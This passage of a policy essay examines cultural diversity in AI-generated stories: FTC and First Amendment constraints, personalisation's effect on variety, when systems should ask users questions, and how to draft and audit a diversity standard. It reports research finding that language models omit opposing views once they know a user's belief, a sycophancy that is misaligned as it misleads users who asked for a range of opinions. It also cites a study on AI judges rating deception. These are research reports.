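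Kevin Moriarty, who advised an earlier FTC chair, thinks the proposal is narrower than its language suggests. In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026), he argues that the legal theory applies to what companies claim about their models, not to what the models write. A company could make a "woke" chatbot as long as it did not claim or imply otherwise. A company could also comply with both state law and the FTC's policy by following the state's rules and disclosing that it had done so, which undermines the FTC's argument for overriding state law. Sayyed makes the same point.

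Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, three advocacy groups, object to the FTC's proposal mainly on free-speech grounds (*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier*, 2026). They accept that a single fact in an answer can be right or wrong, but argue that "accuracy" has no clear meaning for a language model's behaviour as a whole. They compare the proposal to a rule that newspapers with an undisclosed ideological aim must either change their editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer that satisfies the government. They also consider the proposal one-sided because the FTC singles out "equity" as an objective that companies might secretly pursue.

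Sayyed sees the same imbalance in the FTC's exemptions. The agency exempts some safety restrictions, such as cybersecurity limits, although an undisclosed refusal also keeps users from getting what they asked for.

### How a diversity duty would fare under the federal rules

Neither the purchasing rules nor the FTC's proposal mentions a duty to produce culturally varied outputs, so any forecast must be inferred from rules written for other purposes.

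The truth-seeking principle would clearly count against a chatbot that gave false ethnicities for historical figures in answer to a factual question. It would hardly affect a chatbot that produced ten different wedding scenes, because the user did not ask for facts. For contested questions, Overton pluralism also fits well with acknowledging uncertainty.

The neutrality principle is riskier for a vendor. According to the three advocacy groups, the order lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the ideas it objects to. An official who shares those objections might regard an instruction to vary people's race as an ideological judgement. But the principle allows judgements that users can easily find, so a vendor could publish the instruction or let users switch it off. If another government required such variety, an agency could ask the vendor to disclose what it had changed to comply.

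Under the FTC's proposal, the outcome would probably depend on whether the request left the details open. A user who types "a wedding scene" has not asked for a white gown, so a Tamil wedding does not defeat the user's objective. Sayyed's comment supports this reading, because he argues that requests for advice or creative work can have many defensible answers and that the FTC cannot treat one of them as the "best output". Secretly changing a request that specified a white gown would be much harder to defend.

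The proposal could also discourage companies from correcting a narrow default. Models mostly write about white weddings as a by-product of their data and training, and the FTC might treat this skew as a technical limit, like a hallucination. A company that varied the weddings would be making a deliberate design choice, which is what the FTC proposes to examine. The correction could therefore attract more scrutiny than the original skew. A short notice, such as "We vary details that you leave open", might remove most of the risk.

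### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US constitution restricts what governments may do to speech, while private companies can generally choose what they publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about state laws on social media, the Supreme Court reasoned that platforms express themselves when they choose and arrange other people's posts. It also rejected the idea that a government may "un-bias" private expression to achieve its preferred balance. The three advocacy groups use this argument against the FTC, but it applies at least as well to a law requiring chatbots to represent more cultures, because the government would be deciding that private outputs are skewed and ordering companies to correct them.

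A state may not be able to avoid this problem by calling its rule consumer protection or professional regulation. Sayyed cites *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that a law's label does not determine whether it regulates speech, even when the law applies to conversations between a licensed professional and a client.

These principles may not cover everything an AI system produces. *Moody* did not decide the status of AI outputs. In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked whether a person with free-speech rights has made an expressive choice when a language model makes the selection. Developers could reply that they express themselves through training. That argument is stronger for a character they deliberately gave a model than for a preference nobody chose, such as naming the oak when asked for a tree. The ACLU (2026) says that some uses of AI are protected speech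 or editorial activity and others are not.

If courts do protect the outputs, whether a duty survives a legal challenge will depend heavily on its form. The table gives the most likely results, though no court appears to have ruled on any such duty for AI.

| Form of the duty | Probable result in a US court |
|---|---|
| A law setting which cultures appear, or how often | Would probably fail, because the government would be choosing the balance of private speech |
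| A law requiring several alternatives with each answer | Would probably fail, because it forces companies to publish content they did not choose |
| A law requiring a notice that other answers exist | Might survive if the notice is purely factual |
| A law requiring disclosure of data sources or system prompts | Has a better chance, because this information already exists |
| A contract term when a state library or school buys a system | Would probably survive, because the government is choosing what to buy |
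| A company's own diversity policy | Raises no First Amendment problem unless the government pressured the company to adopt it |

The second row would be a serious obstacle to Shur-Ofry's multiplicity if systems had to show users other options. The closest precedent is *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), in which the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The law only added speech, but it still interfered with the editors' choices. Requiring just an alert would be closer to requiring an ordinary product notice.

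Courts generally let governments require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what they sell. The three advocacy groups think a rule requiring companies to publish system prompts might qualify. They are more doubtful about required benchmark results, because many existing tests do not reliably measure what they claim to. The same doubt applies to diversity scores, which depend heavily on the tester's choices. A company could argue that requiring a particular score imposes the government's own contested definition of diversity.

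A voluntary standard can also raise First Amendment problems. The three groups cite *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court treated a state commission's supposedly advisory notices as censorship because the commission backed them with threats of legal action. A diversity standard that officials enforced through threats could face the same objection. Courts would have much less reason to object to a standard that companies could ignore without punishment.

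These constitutional limits bind only American governments. A European or Canadian law could require more variety without having to satisfy *Moody*, and an American company would have to follow it in that market. The company could apply the change only there or use one varied default everywhere. If it used one default, American users would also see more varied outputs, although no American law required them, and the company might have to explain the change to US agencies that buy its models.

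## Personalisation and cultural diversity

A company that can give European and American users different defaults can also give each user their own. Personalisation means adapting outputs to what a system knows or guesses about the user, for example from past conversations, saved settings or the language they write in. It could greatly improve representation. Someone who has asked for a Tamil wedding three times would not have to specify it the fourth time. But that person might never come across any other kind of wedding, and users of the same product would have fewer stories in common.

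### Variety for one user and variety between users

Suppose a product has two equally large groups of users, each with its own story tradition, and the model's default comes from one of them. The effective number can describe the stories one user gets or those of all users pooled together. Dividing the pooled number by the one-user number measures diversity between users. The result is 1 if everyone gets the same mix, and 2 if the two groups' stories have nothing in common.

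| What users get | One user's stories | All users' stories | Between-user diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dominant story for everyone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each group's own story | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Both stories equally often for everyone | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Own story 80% of the time, the other 20% | 1.65 | 2 | 1.21 |

If a company stops giving everyone both stories and gives each group only its own story, between-user diversity doubles and each person sees half as much variety. The pooled number stays at 2, so a tester who looked only at the pool would not notice the change. A tester with a new account might also miss it, because the system would not yet have any data about the user.

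Diversity across users also depends on group size. If 90% of users belong to the dominant group, giving each group its own story produces a pooled effective number of only 1.38. Members of the smaller group gain stories they recognise, but the other 90% of users never see them, so the tradition becomes no better known outside the group.

Personalisation in real products doesn't always make users more different from one another. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) cites a study in which traditional recommendation algorithms made users' choices more alike without narrowing what each person saw by much. This could happen if an algorithm recommends the same popular titles to everyone alongside a few personal ones. Other work cited there found that variety across broad categories can hide narrowing within them. For example, a user might get stories about weddings,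 funerals and births, all from one tradition.

Chatbots with memory seem to give each user a narrower range of answers. *MemBubble* (2026) tests this with 1,000 cases built from real conversations, using tasks that have several valid answers. Across several models and memory systems, remembering a user's preferences caused a widespread loss of diversity in the answers. The memory system was an important factor, so the loss may depend on how developers design memory and not only on the underlying model.

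### Shared and personal writing assistants

Measuring how years of personalised help change the way people write would take a very long experiment. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, approach the question with a mathematical model, published in July 2026. It represents an author's style as a set of frequencies, such as how often they choose a particular word or sentence structure. In every round, each author sees an assistant's suggestions and adjusts:

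next style = (1 − α) × current style + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × assistant's style]

α is the speed at which the author adjusts. λ, the author's conformity, is the weight they give to the assistant's style over their own preferred one. If λ is 0, they end up writing as they prefer, and if it is 1, they end up writing like the assistant.

The model compares three kinds of assistant. The first is the same for everyone and never changes. The second is also shared, but its developer keeps retraining it on what the authors write. The third is personal to each author and learns partly from that author's text and partly from the average of everyone's. The author's own text has a weight of ρ in this feedback, so ρ measures how personal the assistant is.

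If all authors have the same λ, either kind of shared assistant shrinks the gap between any two authors' styles to (1 − λ) times the gap between their preferred styles. With personal assistants, the gap is (1 − λ)/(1 − ρλ) times the original. Thejaswi and colleagues measure diversity here by averaging the squared gaps, so compared with a shared assistant, personalisation multiplies diversity by:

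gain = 1/(1 − ρλ)²

Suppose Ama prefers "however" to "but" 10% of the time when either would do, and Ben prefers it 30% of the time. A shared assistant starts out using "however" in 60% of these cases, and λ is 0.5.

| Assistant | Ama | Ben | Gap in points | Diversity compared with preferred styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 30% | 20 | 100% |
| Shared, fixed | 35% | 45% | 10 | 25% |
| Shared, retrained on both authors | 15% | 25% | 10 | 25% |
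| Personal, ρ = 2/3 | 12.5% | 27.5% | 15 | 56% |
| Personal, ρ = 1 | 10% | 30% | 20 | 100% |

With ρ at 2/3, ρλ is 1/3 and the gain is 1/(2/3)², or 2.25, so the personal assistants preserve more than twice as much diversity as a shared one. This is only 56% of the diversity Ama and Ben would have if they wrote as they preferred. Retraining the shared assistant moves its habits towards the two authors' average but doesn't change the gap between Ama's writing and Ben's.

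Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 authors and ten features of style over 200 rounds, and repeated this 100 times. Average final diversity was about 0.057 with no personalisation (ρ = 0) and 0.171 with full personalisation (ρ = 1). The gain formula doesn't predict this threefold difference, because the simulation used a different measure of diversity and its authors varied in how much they conformed. The measure was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two styles are identical. Diversity started at about 0.175, so even full personalisation left it roughly where it began.

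The model also explains why people might conform more than is good for them as a group. Thejaswi and colleagues let authors choose λ when they all use a fixed shared assistant. An author gains from writing like the assistant, because standard prose is easier to read and reviewers may reward it. The author also loses something by departing from their preferred style, and gains from sounding different from other people. If these three considerations have the weights b, c and θ for every author, and b is greater than θ, then:

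λ that each author chooses = (b − θ)/(b − θ + c)

λ that is best for all = (b − 2θ)/(b − 2θ + c), or 0 if b is less than 2θ

θ counts twice in the formula for the group because one author's unusual style also makes everyone else's more distinctive. Authors have no reason to take this into account when they decide for themselves. If b is 2 and both c and θ are 1, each author moves halfway to the assistant's style, although they would all be better off if nobody moved at all. Diversity falls to a quarter of what it could have been. An author who refuses to conform loses too, because the others' styles are no longer as far from theirs.

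These results depend on what authors value. If nobody cares about sounding different, θ is 0 and there is no conflict between the individual and the group. The formulas also assume that authors' styles differ from the assistant's in unrelated ways. If two authors share the same quirks, one of them can become more distinctive when the other conforms. But the calculation leaves out readers, who may also value variety.

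All of this is theoretical. Thejaswi and colleagues chose the parameters to illustrate the model and did not estimate them from real writers. The model leaves out the influence of colleagues, editors and books, and assumes that every author has a fixed preferred style that AI never changes. The findings on personalisation depend heavily on that last assumption, because it means that a fully personalised assistant returns authors to the style they already preferred. Someone who learns to write with an assistant may not have a settled style.

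The model also covers only style. A personalised assistant could preserve a Nigerian author's turns of phrase and still suggest the same plot to her as to everyone else.

### How knowing the user's opinion changes an answer

For opinions, there is some direct evidence that a system which knows more about a user presents fewer alternatives. Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, built the PluralEval test from about 1,200 discussions on Reddit. The discussions came from forums on economics, politics and everyday moral disputes, such as whether someone behaved badly towards a friend. The test works in four steps:

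1. Software splits the comments in a discussion into single opinions and groups the ones that match.
2. The tester asks a model for a list of different opinions that people might have on the same question.
3. Another model judges which groups of opinions the list covers.
4. The tester repeats the request with a statement of what the user believes and compares the coverage.

Coverage fell when the prompt revealed the user's belief, and it fell most for opposing views. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, and it is striking because the user had asked for a range of opinions. Suppose someone skipped a cousin's wedding, thinks this was fine and wants to know how others might see it. The model becomes more likely to leave out the opinions they most need, those of people who think skipping it was wrong.

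Revealing a belief also made a model worse at judging how common opinions are. Mundada and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 pairs of opinions from the moral disputes and asked which had received more votes. It was right 77.4% of the time without a stated belief and 71.2% of the time with one.

The coverage scores are approximate. People agreed with the judging model on 80% of 100 sampled pairs, and when the model erred, it was usually too lenient, such as by counting a related opinion as a match. This probably inflates coverage both with and without the stated belief, so the drop in coverage is more reliable than the scores. The reference set is also narrow, because it contains only views posted on Reddit, whose users are disproportionately male.

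In this test the prompt included the user's belief, but a system with memory could add it without the user mentioning it again. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which compared ChatGPT's answers for users of different political orientations, warns that people may not realise this is happening if memory is on by default. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) argues that the resulting echo chambers may be harder to detect than those on social media, because they form inside individual conversations. That seems right, since nobody else sees the answers and the user has nothing to compare them with.

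The findings apply more to advice on customs than to stories. A system that sets a wedding scene in the user's own tradition isn't being sycophantic in the same sense, because there is no opposing view to suppress.

### Asking before answering

A system that doesn't know what a user wants can ask. Many chatbots already do, but questions take up the user's time, and most people may be happy with the default. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyses this trade-off with a simple model. A request leaves a number of details open, each with two options. Users fall into two groups with opposite tastes, although a user can differ from their group on any detail. The system asks about some details and guesses the rest. The user's benefit is the number of details, minus one for each question and one for each wrong guess.

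Suppose a request for a wedding scene leaves ten details open, including the clothes, food and music. Most users (95%) want the white-wedding version of all ten, and the other 5% want all ten from another tradition. One question is enough to tell the two groups apart.

| What the system does | Benefit to the 95% | Benefit to the 5% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and writes a white wedding | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
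| Asks one question | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A system designed to maximise the average benefit to users would ask them nothing, and would give the smaller group output with every detail wrong. No one has to be prejudiced for this to happen. Being asked slightly inconveniences each member of the majority, and the minority is too small for its members' much larger gain to outweigh that.

Park and colleagues therefore also consider objectives that give extra weight to the people who are worst served, with a parameter γ that sets how much inequality matters. The system maximises users' average benefit at γ = 0 and, in effect, the product of their benefits at γ = 1. If anyone's benefit is zero, the product is also zero, so asking the question becomes the better choice.

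They tested the idea on the preferences of 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. The system had to work out which two kinds each person liked best, and each question subtracted 0.3 of a correct guess from the benefit. Asking four questions gave the highest average benefit but favoured people with common tastes. The best number of questions rose to nine at γ = 5 and ten at γ = 10. Near-perfect equality therefore required asking everyone about all ten kinds, which lowered the average benefit.

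In the theoretical model, as concern for fairness grows, the best number of questions can rise at first and then fall back to zero, because some very unusual users will be badly served however many questions the system asks. Asking fewer questions also leads to fewer different outputs, since the system has less information on which to base any differences. Park and colleagues conclude that fairness and output diversity have no simple relationship.

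The model also shows a risk of treating culture as a list of separate preferences. A system meant to avoid serving anyone very badly may choose some details to suit one group and some to suit the other. In the model, everyone then gets part of what they want, but in a wedding scene the result might be another dress that is part qipao and part kimono.

Park and colleagues assume that the distribution of tastes is known and that questions are equally burdensome for everyone. Neither is likely to be true of weddings around the world. But their model can help identify which questions are worth asking, namely those whose answers settle many other details. The answer to "Where does the wedding take place?" settles far more than the answer to "What colour are the flowers?" Asking about the location also lets users choose a setting without stating their own ethnicity or religion.

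### Personal preferences and shared stories

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that personalisation should replace the usual practice of pooling raters' judgements. Pooled ratings train a model for an average user who may not exist, and the mismatch with real users grows as more preferences are considered. If users split 60 to 40 on each of formality, detail and tone, and these preferences are independent, only 22% of users are in the majority on all three.

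Gârbacea reports that personalised models did 15–30% better than others on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised tasks. She also argues that personalisation helps people with minority preferences without making anyone else worse off. This argument is strong if all that matters is how well each person's answers suit them, which may be nearly the case for the length or formality of an email. It is less convincing for stories, because people also value knowing the same stories as each other.

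Kommers and Holtzman (2026) argue in *AI as Entertainment* that the stories people get from entertainment are a communal resource for making sense of their lives, offering patterns for understanding the past and examples of how to behave in future. AI already provides some of this entertainment. In a survey they cite, a quarter of 1,000 British children aged 9 to 17 used chatbots for fun or escapism, such as games and role-play. Their argument is not specifically about personalisation, but a story that only one person has read can hardly be a communal resource. Two friends can argue about whether a character was right to leave her husband only if they both know the character.

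Between-user diversity can't measure this loss and may hide it. If everyone gets the dominant story, any two users have a story in common. If two equally large groups each get their own story, a random pair of users has about a 50% chance of sharing one. If every user gets a unique story, that chance is zero, but between-user diversity is at its maximum.

Personalised stories are less worrying because people also get stories from films, schools, religion and one another, and the bedtime stories that parents make up have always been private. A shared default also favours the larger group, since the smaller group shares it mainly by giving up its own stories. Losing shared stories could be more serious in a language with few books or films, where AI might supply many of the stories that children hear.

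Gârbacea accepts that very personalised systems could erode the common knowledge that public debate depends on. She also points to the opposite danger, citing a study in which extensive use of a language model led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. If everyone stays neutral in the same way, public debate is not much better off than if people never hear opposing views.

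### When a system guesses a user's culture wrongly

Most users don't tell a chatbot which culture they belong to, so a system that personalises stories may infer it from a name, a location or earlier requests. Even a fairly accurate method will make many mistakes about small groups. Suppose 500 of a product's 10,000 users belong to a group, and the system recognises 90% of them but wrongly assigns 5% of everyone else to the group. It will identify 450 members and 475 outsiders as belonging, so more than half of the users who get the group's stories as "their own" will be outsiders.

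The diversity scores would not reveal such errors, since they would stay the same even if the system gave each group the other's stories. Detecting the errors would require comparing the stories each group receives with what its users say they want.

The harm from a wrong guess about a user's culture depends on how the system uses it. A user can easily correct one odd wedding scene, but a system with memory may repeat the mistake for months. A user who doesn't know about the guess may conclude that the model can't write anything else. If the model also stereotypes the group, the user will get a caricature of someone else's culture.

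A correct guess can be unwelcome too. A woman in Leeds with Tamil parents may want a story about a registry office wedding. She may also be Christian, so a Hindu ceremony would be wrong even if the system correctly guessed that she is Tamil. Gârbacea notes that systems can predict political views, health conditions and other sensitive facts from seemingly harmless preferences. A story that reflects a religion the user never mentioned could disturb them because it is accurate, or endanger them if someone else reads the screen. EU data protection law gives extra protection to data that reveal a person's ethnic origin or religion.

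Inferring the setting from the request is usually safer than inferring it from the person. Park and colleagues give the example of a flag beside the Eiffel Tower, which is probably French whoever asks for it. The user can also see what the guess was based on and change the wording if it is wrong. When the request gives no clue, Gârbacea would have unsure systems ask instead of guessing, and would let users see, correct and delete what a system has learned about them. A system that can't ask could at least use a varied default, since returning to the dominant one would bring back the problem personalisation was meant to solve.

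### Bounded personalisation

To address the risks, Gârbacea proposes bounded personalisation, which lets a system adapt some things to the user but keeps others the same for everyone.

| Rule | Gârbacea's examples | How it might apply to weddings |
|---|---|---|
| Personalise | Style, tone, length, format, level of expertise | A shorter scene, or simpler words for a child |
| Personalise with safeguards | Topics involving values, sensitive content, vulnerable people | Advice on who should pay |
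| Keep the same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety information, content that harms others | The year of Queen Victoria's wedding |

The rule for facts is easy to defend. The choice of a story's tradition is harder to classify, because it looks like a matter of style but also conveys values. It seems to belong with the topics that need safeguards, so that users know when a system is choosing for them and can override its choice.

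The framework depends on distinguishing behaviour that mainly affects the user, such as tone, from behaviour that affects others. In Thejaswi and colleagues' model, however, even style affects others, because each author who conforms makes everyone else less distinctive. Personalising style preserves differences in their model, so this is not an argument against it. But it means that a choice that suits each user can still affect the whole culture.

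Gârbacea also proposes that systems satisfy users' preferences subject to a minimum of diversity. For example, a system could draw one story in five from outside a user's usual tradition, which would give each user an effective number of 1.65 in the two-tradition example. This would have to be limited to open requests, because someone writing an invitation to their own Shinto wedding doesn't want one from another tradition. Somebody also has to choose the minimum, and no evidence shows that one in five is better than one in ten.

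### Visible alternatives

A system can instead write the personalised version and tell the user that other versions exist, which is close to what Shur-Ofry recommends. This keeps the user in control and makes a wrong guess about their culture easier to notice and correct.

Showing people alternatives can distract them. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes an experiment in which people write with no AI, with one general assistant, or with two assistants that have different roles. Its premise is that several assistants may expose writers to more ideas but also require more attention. One line such as "This could also be a Yoruba wedding" would probably distract people much less than a second full story.

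It would also do less, because the result depends on how often people accept the offer. If one in ten of the stories a user reads comes from the other tradition, the effective number is 1.38. If the user always ignores the offer, the number stays at 1. People who already like variety will probably accept most often, so the offer may do least for the users whose reading is narrowest.

### A mode without profiling

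Another model is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms and search engines (at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to provide, for each recommender system, at least one option not based on profiling. Profiling here means automatically using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone, such as their interests. A video platform might comply by letting users sort videos by date or by popularity in their country. The rule covers systems that suggest or rank content, and it doesn't clearly extend to a chatbot that writes a new story.

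A similar mode for chatbots would ignore saved memories and inferred traits and rely on the user's words. People could use it when the system had guessed wrongly about them, and anyone could compare its answers with their personalised ones to see what the system had changed. But its answers would not necessarily be diverse. If the model describes a white wedding by default, everyone gets a white wedding when personalisation is off, as in the first row of the table for two groups. The mode would also need a default that draws on several traditions. In the two-group example, everyone would then get both stories, though some would have to wait for one from their own tradition or ask for it.

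Experience with privacy law suggests that few people would find and use such a mode if it were only optional. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) studied advertising based on people's online behaviour, eight years before the EU adopted the Digital Services Act. He found that consent was a weak safeguard in practice because many people click "I agree" to whatever appears on the screen. He argues that privacy needs both rules that empower people by giving them a choice and rules that protect them whatever they choose. A switch that turns off profiling gives users a choice, and a minimum of variety in the personalised mode would also protect those who never use the switch.

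A law could instead require personalisation to be off by default. This would prevent many unwanted guesses about people's culture. But people who want the system to remember their preferences would have to turn personalisation on, including those whose traditions rarely appear unless they ask.

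## What a deployment standard would have to specify

A legislature could regulate how companies build their products, for example by requiring personalisation to be off by default. It could also make companies publish the results of diversity tests, or set a test result that their outputs must reach and let them choose the method. There is a good case for each approach, but under any of them a company could comply while its users went on getting the same stories.

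### Disclosure, features and outcomes

A duty to disclose test results makes sense when nobody agrees how much diversity is enough. A school choosing a story-writing service could use the results to compare products against its own standard. Disclosure need not expose trade secrets, and Vought advises US agencies against demanding sensitive data such as model weights.

Published figures depend on the test as well as on the product. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) used several AI judges to look for deception in the same conversations. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, 82% of GPT-5.5's conversations passed and 64% of Claude Opus 4.7's did. With Opus 4.7 as the judge, 80% of GPT-5.5's passed and 97% of Opus 4.7's did. If the two companies could choose their own judges, each could pick one that ranked its own model first. A useful disclosure duty would therefore have to specify the prompts,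 the sample and the judge, which is most of the work of writing an outcome duty.

A duty to build in certain features is far easier to enforce, because an inspector can quickly check whether a feature exists. It also works for every kind of request without requiring a list of cultures. Shur-Ofry's 2023 draft of *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle* gives the example of a "regenerate" button.

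But a feature can exist and change very little. For the draft, 26 people asked an early version of ChatGPT for the best television series of the past twenty years. Their answers contained 211 selections but only 21 different series, all British or American. The first 211 selections in an Israeli journalist's Facebook thread included 82 different series, 26 of them from outside Britain and the United States. The comparison is rough because the thread was mostly in Hebrew and people could see earlier replies. Still, pressing "regenerate" 25 times would probably have produced more American series and no Korean ones.

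An outcome duty addresses what users receive. It lets each company use the cheapest effective method, and it doesn't go out of date when people switch from typing to talking. It typically fails when companies meet the target in a way the legislature never intended. *Mission «flash» sur les quotas de chansons francophones applicables aux radios privées* (Provendier and Victory, 2019), a report to the French parliament, describes how radio stations did this with a song quota. A 1994 law required 40% of songs at the main listening hours to be in French or a regional language. The law had an effect, since some stations had been playing as little as 5%, but some later filled 75% of their quota with ten songs.

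### What an outcome duty must fix

An outcome duty has to specify which products and requests it covers, the level at which diversity is measured, the reference set, the measure, the threshold, the exceptions, and who does what. If the legislature leaves any of these open, the company or the auditor will decide it.

A standard should define its coverage and exceptions together, since the duty should apply only to details that the request and the facts leave open. *Beyond Overcorrection* (2025), a benchmark for image generators, penalises both too little and too much diversity. A standard for stories could do the same, though many story requests would be hard to classify.

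French television law offers a precedent for the level at which to require diversity. The regulator, Arcom, assesses a news channel's pluralism over at least a month of output, and in June 2026 it served CNews a formal notice for a lack of pluralism. The European Audiovisual Observatory explains that individual programmes don't have to be balanced, but the channel must not have a structural imbalance in favour of one school of thought. An equivalent rule for a story-writing service would allow any one story to be entirely Tamil but forbid a month in which nearly every wedding in its stories had a white gown.

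Choosing the reference set means deciding what the outputs ought to look like, and data can't settle that. In *Who Should Be Generated?*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) asked six models to invent a US chief executive, 30 times each. Women made up between 77% and 100% of the characters, depending on the model. Women are 33.0% of actual US chief executives and 49.8% of the population. The models over-represented women relative to both figures, but by much more when compared with actual chief executives. All six would have passed a rule that set only a minimum share of women.

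Zheng and colleagues prefer the resident population as the target, arguing that an invented character represents the public of a place, not the people who currently hold the job. They would use workforce figures only if someone had defended matching the workforce as a goal. The choice of target matters a great deal, since across 51,840 generated characters, replacing population shares with equal shares changed a model's distance from its target by 0.28 to 0.36 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

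The standard would have to specify which differences its measure of diversity counts. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse and tracked the nurse's gender and whether the couple were of the same sex. By default the nurse was a woman in love with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, same-sex couples became more common. A test of plots or settings would have missed this, so Rios-Sialer wants the people affected to say which differences matter to them.

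A rule should also combine several measures and fix the sample size. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026), the text source with the highest word entropy, Periodic-400, had collapsed completely and got the worst possible score when its samples were compared with one another. Neither check caught another source that repeated blocks of text within each sample. Farnia, Jalali and Ospanov (2026), in *Exposing Diversity Bias in Deep Generative Models*, show that the expected Vendi score rises with the number of samples, so without a fixed sample size a company could raise its score by generating more pictures.

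No formula can set the threshold, even with a human baseline. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* (2026) points out that the harm from any extra sameness depends on how many people use the model. This is a reason for stricter thresholds for larger services.

Finally, the deployer and the developer hold different information, since the deployer knows what its users receive and the developer knows how it trained the model. Vought recognises that a reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share, and lets agencies ask resellers what they have added, such as system prompts or filters. A diversity standard could divide responsibility in the same way, but it would have to require the developer to cooperate.

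### A specimen clause

The following clause is an illustration, not a proposal. It shows how these choices might look in a rule for a story-writing service.

As an illustration, a clause could apply to any service that writes stories for more than one million users a month in the country, and cover requests that leave the story's cultural setting open. In each quarter, at least 10% of the stories that users receive in reply to such requests would have to belong to four traditions listed in a schedule, and at least 2% to each. A story would belong to a tradition if at least two of three independent readers from that tradition accepted it as one that people there might tell. The clause would not cover users who have chosen a tradition in their settings, or services that tell users they specialise in one tradition. The provider would have to meet these shares, and the developer of the underlying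 model would have to give the provider the test results and controls it needs to do so.

The clause is fairly precise but hard to apply to some ordinary requests. Suppose a parent asks for a bedtime story and gets a rabbit story that belongs to no particular tradition. If such stories count towards the total, a service that writes mostly animal stories will fail, however varied its stories about people are. If they don't count, the service can avoid the duty by writing about rabbits whenever it would otherwise have to choose a culture.

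Critics of the French song quota, which doesn't apply to speech, similarly complain that a later tightening led stations to replace music with talk at peak hours. Provendier and Victory point out that growing competition from other media might explain the change just as well.

Suppose someone asks for "a story about Priya's wedding". The name suggests an Indian family but doesn't settle the setting or the religion. A provider that sorted requests itself could label this one open or closed depending on which improved its figures, so the sorting rules would have to be public and the auditor would have to apply them.

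A service could also satisfy paragraph 2 by giving a tenth of its users only stories from the listed traditions and everyone else only white weddings. This is possible because the clause measures variety between users rather than within what each person sees. A further paragraph could require the service to give anyone who makes ten open requests in a quarter stories from at least two traditions.

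The exemption for specialised services is also too broad. It should protect a small company that writes only Yoruba stories, but a very large company could use it by claiming to specialise in "Western storytelling". Limiting the exemption to the listed traditions would prevent this.

### Working through an audit

An auditor might begin by checking whether each listed tradition appears at all. If a tradition accounts for 2% of stories, the chance of missing it in n independent stories is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% when n exceeds ln 0.05 / ln 0.98, or about 148.3, so the auditor needs at least 149 stories.

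Estimating a share takes more. For a share p and a margin of error m, with 95% confidence, the number is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

With p at 10% and m at 3 percentage points, n is about 384.

| What the auditor wants to know | Independent stories needed |
|---|---|
| Does a tradition with a 2% share appear at least once? | 149 |
| Do four such traditions all appear? | 217 |
| Is a share of about 10% accurate to within 3 points? | 384 |
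| Is a share of about 2% accurate to within 1 point? | 753 |

Finding one story from a tradition doesn't show that its share is 2%. A tradition with a 0.5% share would appear at least once in a sample of 149 stories about half the time. If the auditor required all four traditions to appear in the sample, a service that gave each exactly 2% would fail nearly one audit in five.

These numbers assume that stories are independent, but stories written for the same prompt tend to be alike. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) tests each model on 100 prompts with ten stories per prompt, and also checks quality. If the correlation between stories for the same prompt were 0.2, those 1,000 stories would estimate a share only as precisely as 1,000/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 357, independent ones, which is slightly too few to estimate a 10% share within 3 points. Two stories for each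 of 500 prompts would be equivalent to about 833 independent stories. Groups of ten are useful for checking how much variety one person sees, but a tradition with a 2% share would appear in only 18% of them.

The standard must also specify who bears the risk from the remaining uncertainty in the auditor's estimate. If a service fails whenever the estimate is below 10%, one with a true share of exactly 10% will fail about half the time. Lowering the threshold to 7% would let a service with a true share of 8% pass more than three-quarters of the time. A regulator could use the 7% threshold for fines and the 10% threshold to decide which services to test again.

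A larger sample won't correct the readers' mistakes. Suppose each of the three readers wrongly accepts one in ten stories from outside a tradition, and they err independently. At least two of them will then accept the same story 2.8% of the time, so a tradition that never appeared could seem to exceed its 2% minimum. Auditors could detect this by mixing in stories known to be from outside the tradition.

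The CNews case gives an idea of the effort involved. Arcom's *Plurality of thought and opinion* (2026) says the regulator examined 168 hours of the channel's most-watched news programmes, which accounted for more than half of its audience in March 2025. Its staff identified the topics, the views people expressed and the room given to opposing views. Reporters Without Borders complained in January 2026, and the notice came that June, 15 months after the broadcasts. A developer could replace a chatbot's model several times in that period, so the auditor would need to test new versions when they appear and keep the outputs.

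### Why new test accounts mislead

The simplest way for an auditor to collect stories is to open new accounts and type in the prompts, but this misses the effects of personalisation. Suppose a service draws 10% of its stories for new users from the listed traditions, but only 2% for established users, whose tastes it has inferred. If 95% of requests come from established users, the true share is 2.4%, but the auditor measures 10% and passes the service.

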